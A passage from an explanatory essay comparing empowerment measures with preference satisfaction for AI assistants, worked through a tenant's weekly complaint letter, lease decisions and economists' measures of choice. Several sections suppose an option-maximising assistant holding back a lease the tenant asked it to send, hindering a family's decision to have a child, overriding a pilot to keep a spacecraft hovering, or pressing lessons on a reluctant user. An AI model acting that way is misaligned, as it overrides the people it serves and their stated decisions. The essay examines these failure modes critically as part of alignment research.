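where β (beta) measures how accurately the tenant chooses. With β = 0 the tenant picks at random, and with a very large β they almost never make a mistake. There are k possible goals, each with capability p, so I = log₂(k × p^ζ). Adding a letter raises k but lowers p. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), and therefore

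k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With ζ = 2, the menu that gives the tenant the most power has about 6 letters if β is 2 and about 19 if β is 3. When β is 2, the tenant's power is 0.63 bits with 2 letters, 1.09 with 6 and only 0.65 with 20. Channel capacity would keep rising, from 1 bit with 2 letters to 4.32 with 20, because it is calculated as if people used their options perfectly.

Heitzig and Potham attribute this result to people's limited accuracy, but it depends just as much on ζ. With ζ = 1.1, the best menu for β = 2 has about 64 letters. With ζ = 1, there is no best size, because each extra letter adds a little power however often the tenant chooses wrongly. The tenant also makes many mistakes with the best menu, picking the right letter only 60% of the time with six letters and β = 2. The formula also treats every wrong letter as equally likely to be picked, whereas a real menu can group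 similar letters or explain how they differ.

Explanations may do more for the tenant than extra letters. If an explanation raised β from 2 to 3, the tenant's power with six letters would rise from 1.09 bits to about 1.9, and the best menu would then give them 2.40 bits. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham let β vary with the situation so that the robot gains by putting people in situations where they choose more accurately.

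### When to ask for confirmation

People also make mistakes when they give orders. In Heitzig and Potham's example, the person wants the robot to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time. The robot decides in advance how many matching answers in a row it needs before it acts. If the answers don't match, the person starts again. With k answers, the person's capability for either goal is

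C = γ^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k [1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k])

The numerator is the discounted probability of k correct answers in a row. The square brackets contain the probability that the answers don't match and the person has to start again.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 10%, C is 0.891 if the robot obeys the first order, 0.964 if it needs two matching answers and 0.958 if it needs three. C is highest with two, so the robot asks for confirmation once. The 2025 version of the example gave three as the best number because it left out the delay in the first round. The values for two and three are so close that such details can change which is higher.

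Asking more often does not always help people who make more mistakes. In this model, a robot should obey immediately if the person errs 1% of the time, ask for one confirmation at 10%, and ask for two at 30%. At 50%, it should again obey immediately, because the person's answers are random and more questions only cause delay.

A robot that maximises channel capacity has no reason to ask a person to confirm an order, since the measure doesn't account for human mistakes. Heitzig and Potham's robot asks because the person may have given the wrong order. It could do so without any estimate of what the person wants, unlike the robot in the off-switch game, which waits because it is unsure of this. A robot that also values the person's later power has a further reason to ask, because delaying an irreversible act preserves an option and keeps the person in control for longer. Heitzig and Potham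 say that the robot will still obey eventually, because the person could not reach the goal otherwise. Even so, the delay could exasperate a tenant who has already made up their mind.

### What people can do with and without the assistant

When applied to a person with an assistant, channel capacity, effective empowerment and goal-attainment power all treat the assistant's behaviour as part of the person's surroundings. Suppose one tenant can get any of four letters by asking a perfectly obedient assistant, and another can write all four alone. Without discounting, both have log₂ 4 = 2 bits of goal-attainment power. If asking takes one step and writing takes three, then with γ = 0.99 the tenant who relies on the assistant has 1.97 bits, slightly more than the 1.91 bits of the tenant who has the skill to write the letters.

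A measure of power can include what people can do with help, but a single number doesn't show how much of that power depends on the helper. A designer could also calculate the person's power as if the assistant did nothing. If the first tenant could write only one of the four letters alone, they would have 2 bits with the assistant and 0 without it. If they later forgot how to write even that letter, their power with the assistant would stay at 2 bits, and an assistant that maximised that number would have no reason to prevent the loss.

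Heitzig and Potham expect a robot that maximises their measure to act largely as an assistant that follows instructions. In the tenant's case, it would write letters on request. They also expect it to teach people useful skills, but they offer this as an intuition, without proof. If the assistant is always available and always obeys, the tenant gains little from learning to write a notice, because they can ask for one instead. Learning which letters exist and what each one is for would still help the tenant make better requests.

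### Assuming that the assistant may fail

Heitzig and Potham's remedy is to have the robot plan as if, at each step, it had some probability δ (delta) of breaking down and doing nothing, either temporarily or permanently. They suggest setting δ above 1 − γ_r, where γ_r is the discount factor the robot applies to people's future power. If the breakdown is permanent and δ equals 1 − γ_r, the robot gives almost equal weight to the time before and after it. A higher δ gives more weight to the time without the robot.

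Suppose one assistant writes every letter, which gives the tenant 2 bits of power while it works and none after it breaks down. A second assistant spends some of its time teaching, which gives the tenant 1.8 bits while it works and 1 bit afterwards. An assistant that expected to work forever would write every letter. If the time before and after a breakdown counted equally, the averages would be 1 bit for writing every letter and 1.4 for teaching. If the assistant averages power over time with γ_r = 0.99, a breakdown probability of just over 0.2% per step is enough to make teaching the better plan.

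Heitzig and Potham also suggest that the robot should plan for the possibility that it will become corrupted and work to reduce people's power. Someone who relied on a corrupted robot for everything would be worse off than someone whose robot had merely stopped working, so this possibility gives the robot a further reason to leave people with other ways of reaching their goals.

The remedy captures an important part of helping people help themselves. Companies do withdraw products and raise prices, and a tenant who can still write a notice afterwards is better off than one who can't. The remedy also gives the robot a reason to build people's skills without requiring anyone to believe that independence is good in itself. But that reason weakens as δ falls, so a very reliable assistant has almost no reason to teach if designers estimate δ honestly. If they set δ above the true rate, they are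 giving independence extra weight and presenting it as a probability, which again invites the charge of paternalism.

An assistant could also prepare for its own absence without making anyone more capable, by storing a hundred finished letters or arranging for a second assistant to take over. Either would protect the tenant against a breakdown, and the tenant might be happy with it, but Ellerman would hardly call it self-help. The remedy also ignores his concern about motives. An assistant that expected to fail might press lessons on a reluctant tenant, because goal-attainment power does not measure whether the tenant wanted to learn. The lessons would count against the assistant only to the extent that they kept the tenant from reaching other goals, such as a free evening.

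The remedy also works only if the robot's model of the world includes people's skills and how they fade. If the model treats the tenant's writing skill as fixed, even a high δ gives the robot no reason to keep them in practice. Heitzig and Potham offer the remedy as an optional addition and have not shown how a robot using it would behave. Reporting power with and without the assistant as two numbers would be simpler and let the tenant decide how much dependence to accept.

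### Economists' measures of freedom of choice

Economists tried to measure the value of having options well before AI researchers did. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three axioms. Any two menus with one option each give equal freedom, a menu of two options gives more freedom than either option alone, and adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which gives more freedom. They proved that the only way to rank menus that satisfies all three axioms is by the number of options.

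Heitzig and Potham's measure of goal-attainment power ranks sets of options the same way as Pattanaik and Xu's count of options when each option leads with certainty to a different goal, since k such options give log₂ k bits. The two measures can differ when options are similar. Under Pattanaik and Xu's measure, a tenant who can choose between two nearly identical solicitors has as much freedom as one who can choose between a solicitor and a mediator. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids this result if its list of goals doesn't distinguish between the two solicitors.

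Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who choose a menu now and pick from it later, when their tastes may have changed. Under his axioms, the value of a menu is the sum, over all the tastes the person might later have, of the value of the best option for each taste. Heitzig and Potham's formula has almost the same structure. For a perfectly rational person making a single choice, with ζ = 1 and no discounting, the quantity inside their logarithm is the sum, over all goals, of the highest probability of reaching each goal.

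Kreps's account and Heitzig and Potham's measure differ in where the tastes or goals come from. Kreps infers them from the person's choices between menus. If a tenant would never give up anything to have an "off" setting, the setting has no value in his account. Flexibility is therefore a way of satisfying preferences that the person doesn't have yet. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, a working "off" setting is worth a full bit to that tenant, because a cold flat is on the list of goals and the tenant's choices cannot remove it.

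## Views that combine the two aims or replace both

Several writers think that an assistant should follow the norms of its job, or serve the tenant's plan of life or deeper values, rather than try to satisfy the tenant's preferences or increase a measure of the tenant's options. Some technical proposals keep both aims and adjust the balance between them.

### Norms for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, use the name "preferentism" for a cluster of four assumptions, at least two of which they find in most research on making AI systems serve people:

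1. People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a single numerical function can represent.
2. A rational agent maximises expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system serves one person well by satisfying that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. It serves many people well by satisfying their combined preferences as far as possible.

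Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject all four. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and sometimes cannot rank two options. Expected utility theory describes how to pursue preferences consistently, but not which preferences are worth having, and they argue that a rational agent need not follow it. Combining preferences requires comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. It can also let a majority that doesn't notice a harm outvote the people who suffer it.

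They still treat preferences as useful evidence. They accept a numerical reward for jobs like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality. They also point out that the raters who help train language models usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they personally like it. On this reading, developers already train assistants to meet the standards of a job, even if they describe the process as matching preferences.

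Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that each AI system should follow norms that suit its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They suggest that a good assistant stays uncertain about what the person wants, gives weight to values that may matter more than an immediate request, and refuses to harm others directly. When a choice is hard because the options are difficult to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without favoring any option. On this view, empowering people is one of the assistant's duties, and it applies mainly to hard choices.

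Such an assistant would probably write the tenant's Monday letter, since the task is routine. After a few weeks it would also mention that the earlier letters had achieved nothing, as a good human assistant would. If the tenant asked whether to withhold rent, it would explain the likely consequences and leave the decision to the tenant. It would not invent a burst pipe, because landlords must also be able to accept the norms. The assistant therefore has to know what its role requires, which choices are hard for this tenant and whom the letter affects. A goal-agnostic system does not need most of that knowledge, although Heitzig and Potham's robot also needs some understanding of social norms to predict how people will behave.

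People can agree that an AI should be a good assistant and still disagree about whether a good assistant teaches. The proposal mostly changes who decides, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society has to settle the norms collectively. Where no actual agreement exists, they suggest following norms that people would hypothetically agree to. But someone then has to model that agreement, and the model is as hard to check as one of what a better-informed tenant would want. Li warns that the quality of real negotiation may depend on a community's institutions for deliberating, so negotiation could make existing inequalities worse. For example, landlords may well be better organised than tenants with broken heating.

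Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that disagreement does little harm where an AI system hardly affects anyone else, since each party can use a system that suits them. That seems right for lessons in letter writing, which tenants can accept or refuse for themselves. Negotiated norms matter more in deciding what the assistant may write about the landlord.

### Freedoms and life plans

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn Sen and Nussbaum's ideas about capabilities into a formal account of what it means for an AI system to benefit someone. What a person can do or be depends on their resources, personal characteristics such as health and skills, and social conditions such as laws and public services. London and Heidari define a person's freedom as everything that person can do or be, and their real freedom as the part of it that keeps them above a minimum level of every fundamental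 capability.

London and Heidari also separate a person's considered values from their mundane preferences, which may reflect a passing desire. Considered values can have several dimensions with no exchange rate between them. One option is then better than another only if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Suppose the tenant cares about having a warm home and about getting on with the landlord, and we score four options out of 5:

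| Option | Warm home | Relations with the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Polite weekly letter | 2 | 4 |
| Formal notice | 4 | 2 |
| Furious letter | 1 | 1 |
| Mediation | 4 | 3 |

If nobody has thought of mediation, the polite letter and the formal notice are both among the tenant's best options, because each is better than the other on one count. The furious letter is worse than either.

London and Heidari set two minimum conditions for anything an AI system does to a person. The action must leave the person some way to live above the minimum levels, and for each of the person's best options it must leave one that is at least as good. An assistant that never offered the furious letter would meet both conditions, even though it reduced the tenant's options. An assistant that made mediation the only option would breach the second condition, because mediation is worse for relations with the landlord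 than the polite letter.

Adding mediation to the other three options would be a meaningful benefit, since it improves on the formal notice and takes nothing away. A new choice of fonts would be a weak benefit at most. London and Heidari's example of a weak benefit is a smart speaker that lets people play music without reaching for a phone, which for many users does nothing to advance their plans in life. Under their account, the value of a change therefore depends on which options the tenant gains, and a shorter list can count as an improvement.

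An assistant that followed this account would first have to consider how cold the flat is before responding to the weekly request. If the cold threatens the tenant's health, restoring the heating is the most significant benefit the assistant could bring, and it should consider options beyond the letter, such as contacting the council's housing inspectors. If the flat is only chilly, the tenant's own plans matter more. A finished letter adds to the tenant's resources, a lesson adds to their skills, and better enforcement of housing law would change their social conditions. London and Heidari regard choosing between these kinds of help as always an ethical question.

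They also allow some paternalism. In an example they adapt from another philosopher, someone deep in conversation boards a downtown train, and a friend who knows they are going uptown drags them off it. The friend is justified if four things are true:

- the friend knows what the person would choose, given their considered values;
- the person is unaware of a fact that would change their choice;
- there is no way to tell them in time;
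- the burden on them is not out of proportion to what they would otherwise lose.

An assistant drafting a letter can nearly always tell the tenant about a mistake before sending anything, so it could rarely use this excuse.

The assistant would need to know about the tenant's health and skills, what local services are available, where the minimum levels lie, and which of the tenant's wishes reflect considered values. Heitzig and Potham object that this requires a deep understanding of meaning. London and Heidari do not propose to automate their conditions, and they expect that trying to do so would raise serious ethical and technical difficulties. They wrote the model to help designers and ethicists think about AI systems in the same terms.

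It does that well for a single act of help but less well for repeated help. The model treats a person's skills as fixed at the time of the interaction, so a designer who looks only at this Monday will see the value of the letter but miss the value of a lesson. London and Heidari do recognise the danger of dependence. They argue that once people rely on a system for something important, its faults can damage their freedom and well-being, so an ordinary service becomes a high-stakes one.

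### The values behind the request

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want both AI systems and institutions to serve what people value. Their co-authors include Gabriel and Heitzig, who have also contributed to other positions in this debate. They argue that preferences mix values with impulses, addictions, fashions and social pressure, and that a ranking of options cannot separate the values from the rest. They would instead give AI systems "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what people care about and why. In one version, taken from Klingefjord and colleagues, a value is something a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about as more than a means to something else.

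Klingefjord and colleagues tried this out by having a language model interview people about difficult requests, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants began by wanting it to quote the Bible against abortion. On reflection, they were paying attention to things like whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which values it would be wiser to follow in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value was not chosen. This is good evidence that people will accept the procedure, but the study didn't test whether an assistant that used the results would help anyone more.

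When helping with the weekly letter, an assistant of this kind would try to find out what the tenant is paying attention to. One tenant may write every Monday because they refuse to be ignored, and another because they want to give the landlord every chance before going to court, so they need different letters. The assistant might also learn whether a tenant deletes the paragraph about money out of tact or fear, which it could not learn by counting deletions. Unlike a goal-agnostic system, it has to distinguish the tenant's values from their fears and habits, and from ideas that the assistant itself gave them.

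Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that work on thick models is still mostly theoretical. They list as an open question how to tell real help with moral thinking from subtle manipulation. An assistant that discussed the tenant's values every Monday would have many chances to manipulate. Looking for values can also overcomplicate a simple request. Klingefjord and colleagues' method screens out anything people want only as a means. That is sensible when a whole society is choosing principles for a chatbot, but a tenant who asks for £50 off the rent may only need the money.

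### Learning goals slowly or quickly

Heitzig and Potham suggest a way to combine the two aims mathematically. They propose replacing the equal weights that their measure of power gives to goals with probabilities that the robot revises as it observes the person. The tenant's power would then be

I(s) = log₂ Σ p(g) × C(s, g)^ζ

where p(g) is the current probability that the tenant has goal g. When all the probabilities are equal, this ranks situations exactly as the original measure does. When one goal has a probability of 1, only the tenant's chance of reaching that goal counts.

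Suppose the tenant might want a repair, a rent reduction or an early end to the lease. The assistant can write a letter demanding the repair, or use the time to explain how to pursue all three. With some invented numbers, the tenant's capability for each goal is:

| The assistant | Repair | Rent reduction | Early end to the lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| writes the repair letter | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| explains all three | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

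Let p be the probability that the tenant wants the repair, with the rest split equally between the other two goals. With ζ = 2, the sums inside the logarithm are:

- writing: 0.81p + 0.04(1 − p)
- explaining: 0.49

At the start, p is 1/3, so writing scores about 0.30 and the assistant explains. Writing becomes better than explaining once p exceeds 0.45/0.77, or about 58%.

Suppose the tenant asks for a repair letter every Monday, and a tenant who wants the repair is four times as likely to ask for this as a tenant with either of the other goals. A fast learner applies Bayes' rule in full, so each request multiplies the odds of the repair against each other goal by 4. After one request, p is 4/(4 + 1 + 1) ≈ 67%, and the fast learner writes the letter. A slow learner might multiply the odds by only 4^0.1 ≈ 1.15. It would answer the first seven requests with explanations and write the letter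 on the eighth, when p reaches 60%, but most tenants would have switched to another assistant by then.

So even a slow learner ends up serving a single goal if the tenant keeps asking. Heitzig and Potham also mention a rate of unlearning, which can prevent this. If the slow learner raised the ratio to the power 0.8 before accounting for each new request, the ratio would never exceed 2 and p would never exceed 50%, so the assistant would never stop explaining.

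With ζ = 1, the assistant compares the tenant's average chances of success, and writing is better only when p is above 71%. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 for an empowering robot. That setting rewards reliability, so it makes this assistant commit to one goal at a lower value of p.

A slow learner also responds too weakly to plain instructions. Suppose the tenant says "just write the repair letter", and a tenant who wants the repair is a hundred times as likely to say this as one who doesn't. The slow learner would multiply the ratio by only 100^0.1 ≈ 1.58, which raises p to 44%, and would still explain the alternatives. A designer could avoid this by having the assistant learn quickly from what people say and slowly from their habits. Heitzig and Potham suggest exploring the idea of weighting goals by probability but have not tested it.

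They also describe a compromise that keeps the two aims separate. The robot assists the person it works for, perhaps by playing an assistance game, but takes only actions that it expects to keep people's long-run power at or above its present level. The tenant would get a letter every Monday unless the habit made people less able to reach their goals later. This looks like the better compromise for someone who knows what they want, because the assistant withholds help only when it expects a loss of power. However, Heitzig and Potham note that this limit may be impossible to meet. If the tenant's health is failing, their power may decline whatever the assistant does, and the designer would need another rule for choosing among actions that all fail the test.

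### Rules that developers write down

Companies that offer assistants have to turn such ideas into instructions for their models. In constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and the developer then trains it on the revisions. OpenAI's Model Spec is also written in ordinary language. OpenAI's principle combining the two aims leaves open which takes priority when a tenant only wants the letter.

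Edelman and colleagues doubt that written principles can settle such cases. They imagine a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. An assistant told to be helpful could follow that instruction by giving the answers so that the student passes, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the concepts without answering. Edelman and colleagues argue that the assistant would choose by matching patterns in its training data, with no guarantee that it would choose the same way next time. Adding "but be safe" to the instruction after something has gone wrong might make the assistant refuse to give any medical advice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had been more hopeful a year earlier, when they described constitutional AI as a step towards training assistants on norms for their role.

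The exam example is a strong objection to slogans but a weaker one to detailed rules. A developer could write that the assistant does what an adult asks and offers to explain, with exceptions for study modes and university rules. These rules are ordinary text, yet they rank the request above capacity and settle both the exam and letter cases. Edelman and colleagues exempt law from their criticism because it includes precedents and procedures for interpretation. A developer's rules would come closer to law if they included a ranking and a set of decided cases. Somebody would still have to decide cases the rules didn't cover, such as that of a tenant who has sent the same useless letter for a year.

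It is also hard to check that a model has learned such a ranking. Li cites a 2025 study by Khan and colleagues, who found that surveys of language models' cultural values gave unstable results, which sometimes reflected the design of the test more than the model. Companies have released many new models since then, but this is still a reason to test behaviour directly. A developer who wants to know how an assistant handles a weekly request would learn more by giving it a series of fifty weekly requests than by asking it whether it respects autonomy.

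## Whether more options means getting what one wants

If empowerment and preference satisfaction were equivalent, a designer would not have to choose between them. People with more options can usually get more of what they want, so an assistant that increased their options might satisfy their preferences without learning them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves a limited version of this idea. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, has argued for a much stronger version. Choices in which a person gets what they want by giving up options are a problem for both versions.

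### A floor under the average reward

The proof concerns effective empowerment, the information that a person's actual choices carry about later states. Theorem 3.1 of the paper is

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where E is effective empowerment, e is about 2.718, and J is the reward the person achieves, averaged over all the goals they might have and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. β measures how accurately the person chooses. The theorem assumes that people are noisily rational, so that they choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the reward they can expect after it. If two actions are worth 0.8 and 0.6 and β is 5, the person picks the better one 73% of the time.

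Rearranging the formula gives a floor under the average reward:

J ≥ (e/β) × √E

The formula uses natural logarithms, so 1 bit counts as about 0.69. With β = 5, an effective empowerment of 1 bit guarantees an average reward of at least 0.45, and 4 bits guarantee at least 0.91. With β = 10, 1 bit guarantees only 0.23. The guaranteed minimum is lower for more accurate people because their actions depend on their goal even when little is at stake, so the same amount of information is weaker evidence that they are doing well.

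The proof has three steps:

1. Over a long enough period, the direct effects of an action fade. The action then carries information about the distant future only by revealing which goal the person has.
2. A noisily rational person's actions reveal their goal only if the goal affects which actions are worth taking. If every action were equally good for every goal, people would choose at random and reveal nothing.
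3. Actions that reveal a lot must therefore make a large difference to the person's reward, and this difference can't be larger than the reward itself.

### What the theorem assumes

Besides noisy rationality, the theorem makes three assumptions. One is that each of the person's possible goals divides a fixed amount of reward among the states, with every division equally likely. On average, a flooded flat is then worth as much as a warm one. According to the paper's appendix, the argument also works for some other distributions of goals, but generally needs a correction term in favour of the states people are more likely to want. To calculate that term, a designer would have to know what people in general want, though not what this person wants.

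The proof also assumes that every state can be reached and that the starting point stops mattering in the long run. The second assumption rules out permanent consequences. It holds for a video game that restarts after each round, but not for a life in which people have children, spend their savings and die.

The theorem also requires a long horizon, meaning a "sufficiently large" discount factor γ, but gives no threshold. Suppose a tenant with β = 1 sets the heating almost at random each hour and gets an average reward of about 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the formula gives a floor of 0.61, which is above the tenant's actual reward, so this horizon is too short. With γ = 0.99, the floor is 0.19, which is correct but not very informative. The floor drops because each setting carries less information about a more distant hour.

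Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average over possible goals. An assistant could raise the average by helping with nine goals while making the tenth unreachable, which would leave people with the tenth goal worse off. And if everyone has the same known goal, observing their actions provides no new information about it, so the guaranteed minimum falls to zero in the long run.

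Raising the floor may not raise the average reward either. Suppose one assistant gives people an average reward of 0.8 with a floor of 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 with a floor of 0.4. Maximising effective empowerment favours the second assistant, although the first gives people a higher average reward.

### Reaching goals requires influence

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a result in the opposite direction. A person who can reliably reach many different goals must have a high channel capacity, because an observer could usually tell from the outcome which goal the person was pursuing. For example, if a tenant has one of four mutually exclusive goals, and would reach whichever one they had 90% of the time, their channel capacity must be at least 1.37 bits.

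However, a high channel capacity does not guarantee that a person can reach any goal, as with the board of seven useless switches. A person may also fail to reach a goal even when events reveal what it is. If someone shuffled the buttons for four letters so that each button sent the wrong one, an observer who knew about the shuffle could work out which letter the tenant wanted, but the tenant would never send it.

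The theorem about effective empowerment seems to conflict with this because it assumes that people are as likely to want any arrangement of the switches as anything else. Under that assumption, a person with the board does get some of what they might want. The link between options and reward therefore depends heavily on which goals are counted. When Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated random situations without useless switches or shuffled buttons, their measures of influence, revealed goals and attainment still agreed on the best situation only about half the time.

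### Cannell's convergence argument

In 2022, Cannell argued that a safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values, because it can empower people instead. Whatever someone wants in the distant future, they will probably do better if they are alive, healthy, knowledgeable and rich by then. Long-term plans for very different goals therefore begin with the same steps. He concludes that as people discount the future less, the best plan for almost any goal approaches the plan that gains the most options. An AI that followed this plan on people's behalf would also avoid locking in their present values, which matters if those values will change in ways nobody can predict.

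The claim about early steps has good support. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues showing that optimal agents tend to acquire power across a wide range of objectives. A young person who wants to be a doctor, a sculptor or a parent has reason to stay healthy and save some money, and an assistant could help with both without knowing which of these the person wants to be.

People gain options to use them, and their plans diverge when they do. Patience makes their plans converge on gaining options, but it can also make them postpone using those options forever. Suppose savings grow by 5% a year and a person values next year's spending at 99% of this year's. Waiting a year multiplies the value of their money by 1.05 × 0.99 ≈ 1.04, so they always prefer to wait and never spend anything. If they valued next year's spending at 90%, the figure would be 0.945 and they would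 spend the money now.

Cannell concedes that gaining options approximates only the long-term part of what people want, and that an AI maximising options would always choose saving money over an expensive meal eaten alone at home. He proposes covering short-term enjoyment with a learned model of human wants, which he expects to be much easier to build than a model of long-term values. But he thinks many apparent sacrifices of options are exchanges, as when paying for a dinner with friends turns money into social standing. That may be true of some dinners, but most people would want to see their friends even if it did nothing for their standing.

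### Choices that use options up

Long-term goals, like short-term enjoyment, can conflict with having more options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family who decide to have a child and then have far fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant that only maximised their options could have a reason to hinder that decision. The paper describes this kind of conflict as perhaps the main risk of the approach. A model of short-term wants would not remove the conflict, because having a child is a long-term goal.

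A critic of Cannell's argument pointed to a simpler case, in which Du and colleagues' assistant helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the assistant overrode the pilot and hovered. A craft has more ways to move in the air than on the ground, so landing reduced the pilot's empowerment even though it was the purpose of the flight.

The pilot and the parents lose options as a side effect of getting what they want, but someone who takes a vow wants to lose options. A promise to stay married or give up drinking is valuable partly because it makes the alternatives harder to choose, and an assistant that kept those alternatives open would defeat the promise's purpose.

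### A decision in two steps

Suppose the tenant's heating now works and they want to stay in the flat. The landlord offers a lease with no break clause, which for simplicity never ends. At the first step, the tenant signs the lease and asks the assistant to send it, and the assistant can send it or hold it back. At the second step, the tenant chooses between the flat and homes in three other towns. If they choose the flat without the lease, the landlord will let them stay with probability 0.6, and otherwise they end up in temporary lodgings. With the lease, they can only stay.

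If the possible goals are living in each of the four homes, the results are:

| | Assistant sends the lease | Assistant holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the tenant gets to stay | 1 | 0.6 |
| Channel capacity at the second step | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Goal-attainment power at the second step, ζ = 2 | 0 bits | 1.75 bits |

Sending the lease serves the tenant's goal, but holding it back scores higher on both channel capacity and goal-attainment power. Effective empowerment gives the assistant no reason to do either, because a tenant who would always choose to stay scores zero in both cases.

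A lease offer increases the tenant's power before they sign, because it guarantees that they can stay if they want to. An assistant that maximised that power could work hard to obtain the offer, then resist when the tenant tried to accept it.

### Changing how far ahead the assistant looks

Cannell replies that the game in the spacecraft example is too short. A real craft would run out of fuel and crash, and a pilot who landed safely could fly other missions, so an assistant that looked years ahead would land. That is a good answer for spacecraft, but the further ahead an assistant looks, the more options it would count as lost to a permanent lease or a vow.

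A shorter horizon has the opposite effect. An assistant that looked one week ahead would give little weight to the options the lease ruled out, but it might keep the spacecraft hovering. It would also be less useful. In the grid-world tests in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, an assistant that considered only the next step did far worse than one with a discount factor of 0.9.

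Temporary commitments are easier for the assistant to make. Suppose the lease lasts two years, after which the tenant can move to any of the other towns. With a monthly discount factor of 0.99, the tenant's capability for each of those towns is 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79. Sending the lease then gives them log₂(1 + 3 × 0.79²) ≈ 1.5 bits of power, still less than the 1.75 bits from holding it back. With a discount factor of 0.999, sending it gives them 1.95 bits, so the assistant sends it. More patience helps here because the lost options return.

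Cannell also suggests that an AI could maximise people's options at a fixed date, such as 2048, and be indifferent to how they used them in 2049. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, agrees that this would stop the AI from opposing what people did after that date. But the AI could still oppose a couple who wanted a child in 2047.

### Counting reached goals

Another reply is to give people credit for what they already have. Heitzig and Potham assign a capability of 1 to a goal that already holds, slightly more than to a goal the person is certain to reach one step later, so the pilot keeps full credit for having landed. If the only goals are being in the air and being on the ground, and γ is 0.99, a hovering pilot has about 0.99 bits of power. After landing, the pilot has the same 0.99 bits if they can take off again, but none if they can't.

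The lease is like a landing from which the pilot can't take off again. The zero in the table already includes full credit for living in the flat, but the lease removes three other goals. Giving extra weight to goals people have already reached would help, but it could make the assistant preserve whatever situation they happened to be in, since a tenant who hated the flat would get the same extra credit for living there.

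Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that goals can also describe what happens over time, such as never entering a room. A designer can therefore put a vow on the list, but goals that conflict with it may still outnumber it. Suppose a person wants not to drink for 30 days and has a 50% chance of managing it without help. If the list also contains 30 goals of having a drink on a particular day, any of which the person could reach, they have log₂(0.5² + 30) ≈ 4.9 bits of power. Locking the drinks cabinet for the month would guarantee that they keep the vow but reduce their power to zero.

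### Recognising a decision

An assistant could protect a person's options until they had decided, then help them carry out the decision. The coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues trained does something like this when it writes only the predictable code. An assistant trained the same way to help with leases might let the tenant decide whether to sign, then complete the routine forms that follow. Nothing in its training would lead it to obstruct the signature, because it learns only which text to complete and does not plan to preserve later options.

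The method treats predictable choices as decisions already made. This works well for routine code, but people make their largest commitments rarely, and others often can't predict them. An assistant that had to act before the tenant said anything would have to estimate what the tenant wanted, and would then no longer be goal-agnostic. Suppose it thinks the tenant wants to stay with probability p and otherwise wants to move to one of the other towns. Sending the lease satisfies the tenant with probability p, and holding it back does so with probability 0.6p + (1 − p), so sending it is better only if p is above about 71%.

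The tenant in the example has asked the assistant to send the lease, so the assistant hardly needs to guess what the tenant wants. It could check that the tenant has read the terms and then send the lease. This solves the problem by giving a stated request priority over the measure of options.

### Adding a preference term

Designers can also add to the objective an estimate of what the person wants, as Cannell proposes for short-term enjoyment. Suppose the assistant maximizes the tenant's chance of getting to stay plus w times their goal-attainment power. Sending the lease scores 1 and holding it back scores 0.6 + 1.75w, so the assistant sends the lease if w is below about 0.23.

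A weight that works for this tenant may fail for someone with more alternatives. If the tenant could move to any of 63 other towns, holding the lease back would preserve almost 6 bits, and w would have to be below 0.07. The assistant would then most strongly resist commitments by people with the most alternatives, although having many alternatives doesn't make someone less sure of what they want. A very low weight avoids this, but then the preference term determines nearly every decision. The measure of options is still useful when the assistant has little idea what the person wants, or when two acts would satisfy them equally well.

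### Where human values come from

Cannell has a deeper reason for expecting more options to bring people what they value. He thinks most human drives, including curiosity, fun and the desire for status, grew out of option-seeking or serve it. On his account, infants learn to care about what their parents think because their parents control so much of their world. He makes an exception for sexual attraction and related feelings such as love. If he is right, an AI that maximised people's options would preserve most of what they care about.

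Byrnes objects that people and animals want many things before they could know that those things are useful. A baby mouse flees from an approaching bird the first time it sees one. A child plays for fun, with no idea that play builds skills for later. Evolution may have favoured such drives because they tended to keep animals alive and capable, but people don't experience fun or friendship as a means to having more options. Byrnes adds that even if these drives roughly match option-seeking, the match could fail in unfamiliar conditions. For example, if an AI cared only about people's options and found that automatic contracts let them cooperate more effectively than trust and friendship do, it would have no reason to preserve those feelings.

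The dispute about infants matters less than it first appears. Even if a child first sought friends because they were useful, an adult can value a friend for the friend's own sake, and would lose something if an AI replaced that friend with a more useful arrangement. Cannell's account of where values come from therefore doesn't show that options are an adequate substitute for what people value. But people need some options to pursue anything they value, so Byrnes's argument doesn't show that options are unimportant.

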